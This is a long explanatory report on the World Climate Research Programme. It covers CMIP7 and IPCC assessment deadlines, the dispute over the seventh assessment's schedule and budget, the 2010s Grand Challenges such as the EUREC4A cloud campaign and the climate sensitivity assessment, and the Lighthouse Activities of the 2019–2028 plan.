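CMIP's fast track has a deadline because governments expect another IPCC report, and the WCRP does not control when that report appears. The WCRP coordinates research, and the IPCC assesses the results. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on environmental talks, the IPCC has 195 member countries and does no new research or climate monitoring.

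In each assessment cycle, Working Group I reports on the physical science, Working Group II on impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III on reducing emissions. A synthesis report then summarises all three (Keating, *Q&A*, 2026). Climate modellers follow Working Group I's schedule most closely because its report relies most directly on their results.

According to an IPCC newsletter for researchers, a journal must accept a paper by a set cut-off date for IPCC authors to include it in a report. That date therefore affects every earlier step in the research.

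### Working back from the cut-off

Under the original plan for the sixth assessment, governments would meet to approve the Working Group I report on 12–18 April 2021, and journals had to accept papers by 30 September 2020. The gap of about six and a half months gave authors time to finish the text and governments time to review it.

Scientists had to submit their papers earlier still. Working Group II originally set the submission deadline for 1 July 2020, nine days before its second draft was due. Before submitting, a research team had to download the model results, analyse them and write the paper. Modelling centres had to run the experiments before that, and could not start until CMIP had settled the design and supplied the inputs. Planning for CMIP6 began in 2013, eight years before the report that used its results.

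Modellers knew the rough dates well in advance. In slides for the WCRP's modelling group, the Canadian climate modeller Greg Flato listed provisional cut-off dates, some with question marks, for the Working Group I report and two of the three special reports due in 2018 and 2019.

The IPCC can move a cut-off, as it did during the pandemic. After surveying climate scientists and journal editors, it extended Working Group I's cut-off by four months, to 31 January 2021. The approval session moved to late July, according to the IPCC's *Summary of the Changes to the AR6 Schedule* (2021). In *Analysis of the WGI contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report*, Chavelli and Connors (2022) counted 13,487 separate references in the finished report, including 290 from 2021. Many of those 290 would probably have missed the original cut-off.

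### The fast track for the seventh assessment

A task team proposed the first list of fast-track experiments in September 2023, two months after the seventh assessment began. It consulted modelling centres and the wider community twice before sending a final list to the WCRP's working group on coupled modelling, which endorsed it. The project was first called the AR7 Fast Track, after the seventh assessment report, but CMIP (2025) renamed it the Assessment Fast Track because many national and regional assessments also use the results. The schedule still depends on the IPCC. CMIP states that there can be no definitive timeline until governments approve one for Working Group I.

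| Date | IPCC Working Group I | CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seventh assessment begins | |
| September 2023 | | First list of fast-track experiments |
| March 2024 | | Final list goes to the modelling working group |
| February 2025 | Governments agree the report's outline | |
| December 2025 | Authors meet for the first time | |
| April 2026 | Authors meet for the second time | Centres are starting the first simulations |
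| June 2026 | | Archive is ready to publish data |
| August to October 2026 | Experts review the first draft | First results are arriving |

The experts reviewing the first draft can have seen very little research based on CMIP7. In mid-2026, data from an Australian model were among the first submitted, and most of the output was due in the second half of the year, according to *What's next*, a guide from the agricultural research network CGIAR.

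Missing the cut-off would matter partly because the scenarios have changed. CMIP7's highest emissions scenario is lower than CMIP6's, and a preliminary estimate suggests that CMIP7's lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. If few CMIP7 papers appear in time, the IPCC will have to rely more on simulations that use the older scenarios.

The IPCC had not published a cut-off for this report by early December 2026. As a rough guide, journals had to accept papers for the sixth assessment about six months before the report was approved. If the gap were the same and approval came in May 2028, the cut-off would fall in about November 2027. A team that downloaded its data in December 2026 and spent six months on analysis and writing would submit in June 2027, leaving about five months for review and revision.

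In April 2026 CMIP's leaders told the Joint Scientific Committee that researchers were concerned peer review was too slow for this gap. The committee agreed to work with them on a public statement recognising the problem. A statement might persuade some editors to prioritise these papers, but the WCRP has no authority over journals, and faster reviews could be less careful. The IPCC could help more by moving the cut-off, as it did in 2020, if governments allowed enough time before approval.

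Some researchers must wait even longer for their data, because regional climate models, ice-sheet models and studies of impacts on crops or rivers all start from CMIP output. A schedule that gives the modellers who produce that output just enough time can therefore be too short for these researchers, whose results matter especially to Working Group II.

Groups outside the WCRP plan around the same dates. The IAMC, the consortium of economic modellers who produce emissions scenarios, set a deadline of 29 September 2026 in its *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* for teams that wanted their scenarios considered for a first draft. Scenarios submitted later could still qualify if the teams published them before the cut-off.

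### Syntheses and a joint workshop

The WCRP also organises large review papers that collect the evidence on one question before the IPCC's authors have to judge it. Its 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity, for example, helped shape the IPCC's 2021 estimate.

Two more papers were in preparation in 2026. One examines how well scientists understand tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. Its organisers told the committee they would submit it to *Reviews of Geophysics* in mid-2026. The other covers two quantities that governments need to set carbon budgets: how much the world warms for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, and how much it warms or cools after emissions reach zero. Its organisers planned to submit it by the end of 2026. If they met those dates, both papers should have a good chance of acceptance before a cut-off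 in late 2027.

IPCC authors have good reason to want such papers. In the *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023), 152 of the 234 authors and review editors replied, and 72 per cent of them said that large reviews or assessments by the scientific community were useful. The number of publications on climate change grew by more than 500 per cent between the fourth and sixth assessments, much faster than the author teams grew. A synthesis saves those teams work, but it also gives the scientists who write it considerable influence over how the IPCC first sees the evidence.

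In November 2025 the WCRP and the IPCC held a joint workshop on high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences. The workshop report identifies priorities for research and for supporting the seventh assessment, according to *WCRP–IPCC Report of the Earth system high impact events, tipping points*, a notice from NF-POGO Alumni, a network of ocean scientists. The IPCC can therefore help identify what scientists should study next, even though it does no research itself.

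### Whether the deadlines help or distort research

A fixed date gives separate research groups a reason to finish comparable work at about the same time. It also makes them choose which experiments to run, and the fast track has far fewer than CMIP6. When CMIP surveyed modelling centres about an early version, every centre willing to take part said it would prioritise these experiments (*Fast Track v1 survey analysis*).

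An IPCC report also helps scientists explain to funders why they need a simulation soon. In 2026 the WCRP focused a pitch to the finance sector on CMIP and its regional modelling project, CORDEX, presumably because their practical use is easy to explain. The pitch is weak evidence of how funders respond, since national agencies paid for climate models long before the IPCC existed.

Critics reply that the same deadline favours projections, which the IPCC needs in every report, over slower work on understanding the climate and improving models. Reviewers heard during the 2018 review of the WCRP that CMIP and the IPCC may have held back model development. In the fast-track survey, some centres thought the timeline might force them to reuse their CMIP6 model, and expected the results to differ little from before. Nine also complained that there were too many experiments. Reusing a model can still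 be worthwhile because it separates the effect of new inputs from that of model changes, but it shows little about whether the science has improved.

Modelling is prominent in the research the IPCC cites. Chavelli and Connors used a commercial database that sorts papers into topics automatically, and found that almost half of the references in the 2021 report fell into one group, labelled "Climate models; Model; Rain". No other group had as much as 10 per cent. But the label is very broad and would include many studies of how rain forms or why models fail. The count also covers only what IPCC authors cited, so it cannot show whether IPCC deadlines distorted what scientists chose to study, and there is no comparable record of climate science without those deadlines.

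IPCC authors who answered a survey by Connors and colleagues generally wanted more time for research and preferred the next Working Group I report to wait until the next CMIP was ready, but many stressed that policymakers needed an update sooner. Those who had dropped out during an assessment were probably less likely to reply, so the survey may understate frustration with the process.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment's schedule

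In January 2024 governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029. Six successive meetings, from Istanbul that month to Addis Ababa in October 2026, then ended without agreement on when the three working groups should report.

The dispute is over whether all three reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends in late 2028 at the COP33 climate summit. The stocktake reviews collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, lists many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries among those that want the reports in time. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, leave time to fill research gaps and make it easier for more countries to take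 part in the reviews.

Delegates in Addis Ababa reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
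| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Under every option, only Working Group I would report before then, although under options 1 and 4 all three working groups would report before the summit.

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed a timeline by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026). At an online meeting in early December, governments postponed the decision until a session in Singapore in March 2027. The fastest schedules are therefore probably no longer possible, unless the authors can work faster than Skea expected.

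### Money and American participation

The unresolved schedule also blocked agreement on the budget. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) noted in March that a new budget had to reflect how much work the authors would do and when. Some countries objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour a particular timeline.

In April, the IPCC had enough money for the near future. It spends about 9 million dollars a year, which governments contribute voluntarily. Its trust fund had fallen by roughly 30 per cent in recent years, partly because the United States stopped contributing, which left a gap of 2 million dollars. In Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, the geographer Mike Hulme estimated that five or six countries could fill this gap with less than half a million dollars each. Skea expected the money to last through 2029 except in the worst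 cases.

By December he was calling the situation "existential". The immediate danger was that the IPCC would lose permission to spend its existing funds. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat could not pay for its daily work or for authors to meet in person (post quoted in Carbon Brief's December *Q&A*, 2026). Scientists working on the reports had already warned about funding and timelines in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

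Governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December, and the IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries could take part in the online talks, after more than 30 had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections.

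The IPCC would find American scientists harder to replace than American money. In February 2025, The Japan Times reported that the administration had ordered government scientists to stop work on the IPCC's assessment, and that NASA's chief scientist would miss the panel's meeting in Hangzhou. Past assessments drew about 18 per cent of their authors from the United States, more than twice the share of any other country. Benjamin Horton, a former contributor, said the IPCC would fail without the United States, but the Dutch climate researcher Detlef van Vuuren thought it would survive.

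So far the evidence supports van Vuuren. Eco-Business' *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* reports 55 American authors, second to Britain's 59. About 50 Americans were still taking part as authors or reviewers in April 2026. The greater risk is to the research that future authors will assess. Chavelli and Connors found that American institutions were involved in about half of the 2021 report's references for which they had data. Cuts to American research would take some years to affect the IPCC, as fewer papers were published.

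### What a delay would do to research plans

Working Group I's date varies by only one month across the four options, so the choice among them would barely change the deadline for modellers. Working Group II's date varies by nine months and Working Group III's by ten, so a slower schedule would mainly help people who need CMIP7 results before they can begin their own studies.

In mid-2026, for example, CGIAR listed Africa's first local climate data derived from CMIP7 for adaptation work as still pending, along with studies of how well the new models simulate African regions. Countries that want more time to fill gaps in the research therefore have a scientific case, whatever their political motives. But a delay would leave governments to complete the stocktake without a new assessment of impacts or of ways to cut emissions.

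Modellers would gain more if governments also moved Working Group I's date, but only if they decided soon. A centre that has already settled for its older model cannot easily switch to a new one if the deadline is extended later. Until governments decide, CMIP can offer only a working timeline, and the dates of Working Group I's next two author meetings remain open. Skea acknowledged that this makes planning harder for authors, who volunteer hundreds of hours. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a lead author, thought the uncertainty could exclude some researchers, especially in the Global South.

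## The Grand Challenges of the 2010s

In the 2010s the Joint Scientific Committee chose seven themes, which it called Grand Challenges, to try to influence which problems climate scientists worked on. IPCC reports already influenced when they finished their work.

Each core project covered one part of the climate system, such as the ocean or ice. In a 2015 talk, *Overview of WCRP Grand Challenges and their connection to CMIP6*, the French climate scientist Sandrine Bony said that this structure had a rationale, but that most of the pressing questions spanned more than one project. To estimate how far the sea will rise at a particular port, for example, scientists need to understand ocean currents, melting ice and winds together. The sponsors' 2009 review had also found that the programme lacked focus.

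More than 1,900 people attended the Denver conference in 2011, where the committee collected ideas, and it then announced six themes. The list changed after a meeting in Bern in September 2014, at which more than 75 researchers compared the themes with the gaps in knowledge that the latest IPCC report had revealed. According to Eos' *Future Directions for the World Climate Research Programme*, they found four subjects that the themes covered too weakly. Two of these were the carbon cycle and prediction from one year to a decade ahead, and the committee later added a challenge on each. The final seven were:

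- **Clouds, Circulation and Climate Sensitivity:** how clouds and winds affect future warming and rainfall
- **Regional Sea-Level Change and Coastal Impacts:** how far the sea will rise in different places, and what this will do to coasts
- **Weather and Climate Extremes:** how to explain and predict extreme events better
- **Water for the Food Baskets of the World:** water in the main food-producing regions
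- **Melting Ice and Global Consequences:** how ice responds to warming and affects the climate in turn
- **Carbon Feedbacks in the Climate System:** what warming will do to the carbon stored on land and in the ocean
- **Near-term Climate Prediction:** forecasts for the coming decade

WCRP's *The Grand Challenges ended at the end of 2022* gives the criteria for choosing a Grand Challenge. A challenge had to identify a specific barrier to progress in an important area, and significant progress had to be likely within five to ten years. It needed measurable signs of success and had to attract the best scientists as volunteers. It was also supposed to capture the public's imagination and offer the media a good story. One of the challenges, "Weather and Climate Extremes", names a large field of research, so the committee evidently did not apply the requirement for a specific barrier very strictly.

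Existing WCRP groups provided much of the leadership. The modelling working group led the clouds challenge, and GEWEX led two others, on extremes and on food baskets, according to its *WCRP's Grand Challenges*. The challenges had no research budget and relied on small sums for workshops and planning, which Slingo and colleagues found were becoming harder to obtain. In April 2018 the groups running all seven challenges told the committee that they were worried about money, according to WCRP's *39th Meeting of the Joint Scientific Committee* (2018), and the one on melting ice needed a new chair. The committee planned to conclude the challenges at a conference in 2020, but they closed at the end of 2022, when the programme was already setting up the Lighthouse Activities.

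### The questions about clouds

Slingo and colleagues named the clouds challenge as one that was performing well, under "strong and energetic leadership". Its coordinators were Bony and Bjorn Stevens, of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Bony and Stevens (2012), in *Clouds, Circulation and Climate Sensitivity*, described three barriers and the questions that scientists would have to answer to overcome them:

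- **Clouds and climate sensitivity:** Which cloud processes make models disagree about future warming? Can observations, or evidence from past climates, rule out extreme values?
- **Regional rainfall:** What controls the strength and position of the large-scale winds, and how will they shift rainfall, especially over land?
- **Errors in models:** Which long-standing faults, such as a false second band of tropical rain, come from the way models connect clouds to winds? Would a finer grid remove them?

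They planned to hold small workshops in 2013 and 2014 and to run the challenge until 2020. They acknowledged that existing WCRP projects were already planning many of the activities, but they thought these lacked "coordination, inspiration and intellectual leadership".

### EUREC4A, the 2020 campaign near Barbados

The challenge's best-known fieldwork concerned trade-wind clouds, the small cumulus clouds common over the tropical oceans. According to Universität Hamburg's *Airborne Campaign Solves Parts of the Riddle of Clouds* (2022), these clouds reach no higher than two or three kilometres and cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If warming reduced them, the ocean would absorb more sunlight and warm further.

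Some models simulated a large reduction in clouds as the climate warmed. In these models, clouds carry moist air up from near the surface, and the drier air that mixes down to replace it evaporates the bases of the clouds. Warming strengthens this drying. Very detailed simulations of small areas, and the few available observations, suggested that the clouds were more resilient. In *EUREC4A*, Bony, Stevens and colleagues (2017) proposed a field campaign to resolve the contradiction, and noted that differences in the mixing of moist and dry air might explain half of the variation in climate sensitivity among models.

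Scientists had studied these clouds near Barbados since 1969, but had not been able to measure accurately enough how fast the air was rising or sinking on average over a wide area. EUREC4A solved this with two aircraft. The German jet HALO flew hour-long circles about 220 kilometres across and about 10 kilometres up, releasing dropsondes around the edge. The winds they recorded showed whether air was flowing into or out of the circle, and therefore whether the air inside was rising or sinking. Meanwhile, the French ATR-42 flew near the cloud bases and used sideways-pointing radar and laser instruments to measure how much of the area was cloudy.

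Barbados, France and Germany began EUREC4A, and other countries joined with their own questions. *EUREC4A* (Stevens, Bony and colleagues, 2021) describes about five weeks of measurements in January and February 2020. A British Twin Otter flew through individual clouds, and an American P-3 worked further upwind. The four research ships were the German *Meteor* and *Maria S. Merian*, the French *L'Atalante* and the American *Ronald H. Brown*. Together the aircraft flew about 400 hours, and the teams released some 2,500 instrument packages by parachute or balloon. GATE had used about ten times as many ships, but EUREC4A could also send out drones, underwater gliders and unmanned sailing craft.

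### What the campaign found

The researchers treated the air below the clouds as a layer with a budget. When the depth of the layer is steady, the air that leaves it through clouds must equal the air that enters:

M = E + W

- M is the upward flow through the clouds, which measures how strong the mixing is.
- E is the flow of drier air that turbulence draws in from above.
- W is the upward motion that results when air converges from the sides. It is negative when the air spreads out and sinks.

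Each is a speed averaged over the whole area. During the campaign, E averaged 18.3 millimetres per second and W averaged −0.9, so M averaged 17.4. On average, dry air from above therefore replaced nearly all the air that left through the clouds, as assumed in the drying theory.

The theory failed because of the variation around these averages. W varied from day to day about as much as E did. Strong mixing dried the layer when it came from high E, but the layer tended to be moister when the mixing came from converging air. The two effects roughly cancelled, so stronger mixing did not dry out the cloud bases. There was more cloud when mixing was stronger, and differences in mixing accounted for about half of the variation in cloudiness.

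The researchers then examined ten climate models. Only one reproduced the strong link between mixing and cloud, and it had other faults. The four models in which trade-wind clouds amplified warming most showed a very weak link or the opposite one, which makes a large amplification from these clouds implausible. *Cloud transition across the daily cycle*, a 2023 study, similarly found that models with a realistic daily cycle of trade-wind clouds tend to predict only a weak effect on warming.

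The evidence comes from one month in one region, although the clouds near Barbados are typical of the trade winds. Using it to estimate the response to decades of warming assumes that the processes behind daily changes in cloud will control that response. It has limited bearing on the hot CMIP6 models, whose high sensitivity came mainly from clouds outside the tropics.

### How the 2020 assessment narrowed climate sensitivity

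In 1979 a committee under Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC still gave that as the likely range in 2013. The WCRP's 2020 assessment, by Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues, narrowed that range by combining three lines of evidence.

The first was the physics of individual processes, including clouds, which is not enough by itself. If a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 4 watts per square metre and the Earth sheds an extra 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1°C. If the 1.3 could be wrong by 0.4 either way, the sensitivity lies between 2.4 and 4.4°C. This range extends much further above 3.1°C than below it, which is one reason high values have been so hard to exclude.

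The second line of evidence was the warming since the nineteenth century. It is weakened by air pollution, which has hidden some of the warming, though nobody knows exactly how much. The third was the climate of the distant past, especially the last ice age, for which scientists must infer temperatures indirectly, from sources such as fossils and sediments.

Sherwood and colleagues combined the lines with Bayes' rule. For each possible sensitivity, they asked how probable the evidence would be if that value were true. They multiplied the answers from the three lines, together with a starting probability, and scaled the results to add up to 1. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which only three values are possible and all are equally likely at the start:

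| Sensitivity | Processes | Recent warming | Past climates | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 13% |
| 3°C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 80% |
| 5°C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 7% |

No single line of evidence would give 3°C a probability above 53 per cent, but the three combined give it 80 per cent, because a value that fits all three moderately well is more probable than one that fits only one.

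Multiplying is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent. If the evidence from past climates duplicated one of the other lines, it would add nothing, and the probability of 3°C in the example would be 63 per cent. Sherwood and colleagues judged the real lines to be largely independent. Critics can reasonably question this judgement because scientists use climate models to help interpret all three.

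The assessment's main calculation gave a two-in-three chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and a 90 per cent chance that it lies between 2.3 and 4.7°C. Under other assumptions, the two-in-three range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. The lower limit therefore rose under every set of assumptions tested, but the case for lowering the upper limit was less secure. The EUREC4A result, published in 2022, came too late for the assessment but also casts doubt on very high values.

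Coordination probably mattered more to the assessment than to anything else the challenge produced. Specialists in clouds, recent warming and ancient climates seldom work together, and no laboratory was specifically responsible for reconciling their estimates. The work also depended more on meetings and years of unpaid effort than on ships, so the WCRP could support it on its small budget. In 2018 the committee endorsed a similar assessment of how air pollution affects the Earth's energy balance.

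### Near-term prediction and food baskets

The near-term prediction challenge had the narrower, practical aim of turning experimental forecasts of the next one to ten years into a regular service. Its leaders presented a concept note to the committee in April 2016. WCRP's list of the challenge's publications includes a 2019 paper on making such forecasts operational and another on the chance that global warming will temporarily exceed 1.5°C. WMO now publishes that chance in its annual forecast for the next five years.

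Forecasting centres had begun exchanging experimental forecasts before the challenge existed, so the challenge probably sped up the service rather than creating it. The forecasts could continue after the challenge closed because WMO already had a system of designated centres that could take over the work.

The food-baskets challenge progressed more slowly. In April 2018, seven years after Denver, the committee received a revised scope for the challenge's research. The subject may have been harder to define, because the water available to farmers depends on dams, irrigation and the choice of crops as well as on rainfall. The challenge also had no existing service waiting for a particular product.

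### Whether the themes changed what scientists did

Scientists and agencies used the themes. In February 2015 GEWEX reviewed how far its panels had aligned their work with them. The WCRP and Europe's weather satellite agency organised the sessions of their 2014 symposium on satellites and climate around them. *Designing the climate observing system of the future* proposed that governments give priority to the observations most needed for the challenges. The clouds challenge's list of projects included two model comparisons, one on the effects of air pollution and one on tropical rain belts.

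These examples show that the themes affected how people organised and described research. It is harder to show that they changed what anyone studied. EUREC4A is a good test because its planners wrote that it would address a central question of the clouds challenge. But the campaign drew on an observatory that had opened in Barbados in 2010, before the challenges existed, and on research flights in 2013 and 2016. Bony and Stevens led both the challenge and the campaign, so both probably grew out of their research interests.

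The money for EUREC4A came from many backers, not from a fund for the Grand Challenges. Bony and Stevens had hoped in 2012 that agencies would issue calls for proposals on their questions. The backers listed by Stevens and colleagues include the European Research Council, the Max Planck Society, the government of Barbados, and British, French, German and American agencies. The WCRP is not on the list, and none of the grants carries the name of a Grand Challenge. The WCRP did endorse the campaign, and in 2018 the committee asked its core projects, particularly CLIVAR, to support it. The endorsement may have helped persuade reviewers or attract other countries' ships, but the published accounts do not show this.

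Slingo and colleagues heard that the themes may even have made fundraising harder. A research agency could easily see the value of paying a core project for a specific product, such as a global dataset, but it was less obvious how to support a Grand Challenge. The programme's income from national research organisations had been falling, and witnesses suggested that its growing complexity was partly responsible. But money was already short for other reasons. In 2015 the committee's chair, Guy Brasseur, called the funding of the WCRP and its projects unsustainable and noted competition from other programmes.

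The review's main criticism was that the committee had added the challenges to an already crowded structure. The committee had given little thought to how to govern them, and witnesses disagreed on what a Grand Challenge was. Some challenges operated within a single core project, although their purpose was to connect several. Scientists in the core projects were divided, and some saw the challenges as a distraction from more fundamental work. The secretariat had more groups to support but no extra resources.

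Younger researchers were more enthusiastic and found the topics exciting. The panel still wanted themes that crossed disciplines, but only a few, each lasting ten years at most.

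## The 2019–2028 plan and the Lighthouse Activities

The Grand Challenges added a layer to the WCRP without changing its four core projects. These covered water and energy (GEWEX), the ocean (CLIVAR), ice and snow (CliC), and the stratosphere and its links to the air below (SPARC). The 2018 review panel also asked whether these were still the right projects, and Slingo and colleagues answered with an emphatic "No". The panel thought the projects performed strongly but objected, as the designers of the Grand Challenges had, that each dealt with only one part of the climate system.

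The panel suggested replacing the four projects with three permanent "capability themes". One would cover natural variability and prediction, and another climate change and the feedbacks that strengthen or weaken it, matching the WCRP's two founding aims. The third, on basic processes, would support both. It might be run jointly with WMO's weather research programme, because weather and climate models have the same weaknesses, such as in simulating organised storms. A few research projects within and between the themes would each last five to ten years at most, preferably under younger leaders. The modelling groups would join the themes, and two advisory councils, on data and on modelling, would close.

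The panel offered this as a proposal for discussion. It recognised that scientists in the existing projects might feel disenfranchised, and assured them that ocean and ice research would continue within the themes. It also wanted the structure to follow from a strategy, so it asked for a ten-year strategy and a five-year implementation plan as soon as possible, with significant progress by 2020.

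### What the WCRP kept and what it added

The strategic plan for 2019 to 2028 has four objectives:

- to understand the climate system as a whole, including its chemistry, its living parts and human society;
- to predict its changes from a few weeks to about a decade ahead;
- to work out how it will respond over decades and centuries;
- to connect climate science with the people who need it for decisions.

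The first three are close to the panel's themes. The WCRP therefore seems to have accepted much of the panel's thinking about goals, but it did not reorganise itself around them. It kept all four core projects and added two more. One took in the modelling groups, and the other CORDEX, the regional modelling project.

WCRP's *Science and Implementation Plan* (2025) describes the resulting structure, which was still in place in April 2026:

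| Core projects | Subject |
|---|---|
| APARC (formerly SPARC) | How the atmosphere's motion and chemistry affect climate |
| CliC | Ice sheets, glaciers, sea ice, snow and frozen ground |
| CLIVAR | The ocean and its exchanges with the atmosphere |
| GEWEX | The water cycle and flows of energy |
| Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO) | Models, observations and ways to combine them |
| Regional Information for Society (RIfS) | Climate information for regional decisions |

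| Lighthouse Activities | Subject |
|---|---|
| Digital Earths | Very detailed models that also include human activity |
| Explaining and Predicting Earth System Change | The causes and prediction of changes over one to ten years |
| Global Precipitation Experiment | Measuring, understanding and predicting rain and snow |
| My Climate Risk | Local risks, starting from the decisions people face |
| Research on Climate Intervention | Deliberate attempts to counteract climate change |
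| Safe Landing Climates | Long-term routes that avoid dangerous change |

Unlike the core projects, which have no end date, the Lighthouse Activities are meant to last between a few years and a decade, much like the panel's research projects. They rely on the Geneva secretariat or seconded staff instead of project offices.

The top level did become somewhat simpler. In 2017 it had four core projects, four working groups, seven Grand Challenges and the two advisory councils. The 2025 plan no longer lists the councils among the programme's parts. But some groups were simply moved into core projects, which are large. GEWEX alone had about 40 active projects in 2026.

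The WCRP Academy, which helps climate scientists find training, was originally a Lighthouse Activity too. In 2023 the WCRP made it permanent because its work related to every part of the programme. It is the only activity to have left the time-limited group.

### The Global Precipitation Experiment

Of the six Lighthouse Activities, the Global Precipitation Experiment (GPEX) is the most like the field programmes of the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists are still unsure how much rain and snow falls in many places, especially over the ocean and in poor regions with few instruments, and climate models have persistent errors in simulating precipitation. These problems matter to most of the core projects. CLIVAR, for example, studies how distant oceans shift rainfall over land, and CliC's work depends on estimates of how much snow falls on the ice sheets.

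According to WCRP, GPEX's leaders presented a nine-year timetable to the Joint Scientific Committee in May 2025. In the first three years, the organisers look for large field campaigns to use as "anchor projects". To win GPEX's endorsement, a campaign needs a roadmap and a plan for coordinating with the other campaigns, and the organisers intend to make data sharing a condition. The next three years are the Years of Precipitation, when the campaigns would study what produces rain in different regions and seasons. Scientists would spend the last three years working with the new measurements.

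At a workshop in Kyoto in March 2026, the organisers chose 2028 to 2030 for the Years of Precipitation. Under the nine-year timetable, the analysis would then continue until about 2033, five years after the strategic plan ends. Unless the next plan includes GPEX, the WCRP will abandon it partway through its fieldwork.

GPEX has no ships or aircraft of its own. In April 2026 one of its working groups still had the task of approaching scientists and funding agencies to identify possible campaigns for each type of damaging rain or snow. The WCRP hopes that a shared theme will attract more national money, though there is little evidence that the Grand Challenges did so. A better argument for GPEX is that scientists could compare storms more easily if the campaigns took place in the same few years and published their data under the same rules, even if every campaign would have gone ahead anyway.

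### My Climate Risk and its hubs

Researchers usually produce local climate information by starting with global models and adding detail. My Climate Risk starts instead with a particular decision and works back to the science. Suppose a town's reservoir can cope with one failed rainy season but not two in a row. Researchers would first establish what caused past failures. They would then develop "storylines", plausible accounts of how such events might unfold in a warmer climate, and the reservoir's manager could test plans against them. This does not require an exact probability, which models often cannot supply for a single valley.

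The work takes place in regional hubs, each based at an existing local institution; there were 21 in May 2025. The hubs write their own science plans, and their representatives meet only online so that the cost of travel excludes nobody. Hubs in the Global South tend to concentrate on conditions weeks or months ahead. Other groups within the activity deal with education, early-career researchers and the philosophy of science. The activity has also produced a guide for teachers on climate science and colonialism.

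Ted Shepherd, one of its leaders, asked in 2025 whether the WCRP was ready to give up some control. Local plans should make the research more useful to the people nearby, but they also make it harder to compare results between hubs or tell whether the whole activity is succeeding. The WCRP intends to judge the activity by how many people adopt its methods and by the health of the network it leaves behind.

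### A contested subject

Research on Climate Intervention covers two very different proposals. Carbon dioxide removal would take the gas out of the air and store it. Solar radiation modification would cool the Earth by reducing the sunlight it absorbs, for example with reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Some scientists oppose even research on solar radiation modification because they fear it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

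The committee took up the subject because several parts of the WCRP were already researching it with little coordination. It wanted this work to be transparent, with open data and models, and thought the WCRP could act as an "honest broker" on benefits and risks. This role is reasonable for a body with no technology to promote, but it has been difficult to perform. In May 2025 Nadine Mengis, one of the activity's leaders, reported many outside requests and suggested clarifying the activity's scope and perhaps changing its name. Others at the session had the impression that it focused more on reflecting sunlight than on removing carbon dioxide.

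### Why the implementation plan took until 2025

The strategic plan set out aims, and the Science and Implementation Plan was to specify who would pursue them and how. According to WCRP, the implementation plan was approved in June 2025, when only three and a half of the ten years remained.

The WCRP does not appear to have published a reason for the delay. The sponsors' approval can account for only a few months of it, because the finished document is dated January 2025. Most of the time must have gone into drafting, while the programme's structure kept changing. The WCRP added the activities on precipitation and climate intervention, made the Academy permanent in 2023 and renamed SPARC in 2024. The committee had also promised to consult widely, and the pandemic stopped in-person meetings in 2020. Stan and Naish (2026), the committee's vice-chair and chair, write in *Beyond the Horizon*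 that the plan "evolved" between 2020 and 2025. The finished plan probably mostly recorded changes the WCRP had already made.

Most groups started work without waiting for the plan. Digital Earths, for example, held its founding workshop in October 2022. The plan therefore came too late to be of much help in deciding which groups to create. In May 2025, while the sponsors still had the plan, the committee ordered a task team to start on its successor. ESMO (2025) published its own plan for 2024 to 2033, which, like GPEX's timetable, runs well past the end of the current strategy.

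### Which activities to close

At the same session in May 2025, participants concluded that some WCRP groups duplicated one another's work. The committee decided to send the Lighthouse Activities a short questionnaire about their progress and possible end dates. Tim Naish, the chair, stressed that this was not a formal review.

The committee also planned to review every core project every five years, with some outside assessment, which made several project leaders uneasy. Ed Hanna of CliC described an earlier internal review as "tricky" and was concerned about its transparency and who had been able to speak. Xubin Zeng of GEWEX did not want the committee to sit in judgement on the projects, and Naish agreed that a review should not feel like a courtroom.

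By April 2026 the WCRP had lost its American grant, and the question of closures had become more pressing. The leaders of Safe Landing Climates, who expected to submit two large assessments that year, were willing to finish in 2027 unless somebody proposed new work. Members of My Climate Risk objected to closing, mainly on behalf of the newest hubs. According to the WCRP record, the hubs had also brought in researchers from the Global South, the social sciences and the humanities, and this way of working deserved to continue. One suggestion was for RIfS to take over the hubs eventually.

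The objection has some merit, because a new hub needs time to gain the trust of local decision-makers. But the WCRP planned from the start for the hubs to outlast the activity, which is why it based them at local institutions. Closing My Climate Risk would end its steering group and its place in the programme, but the hubs might continue.

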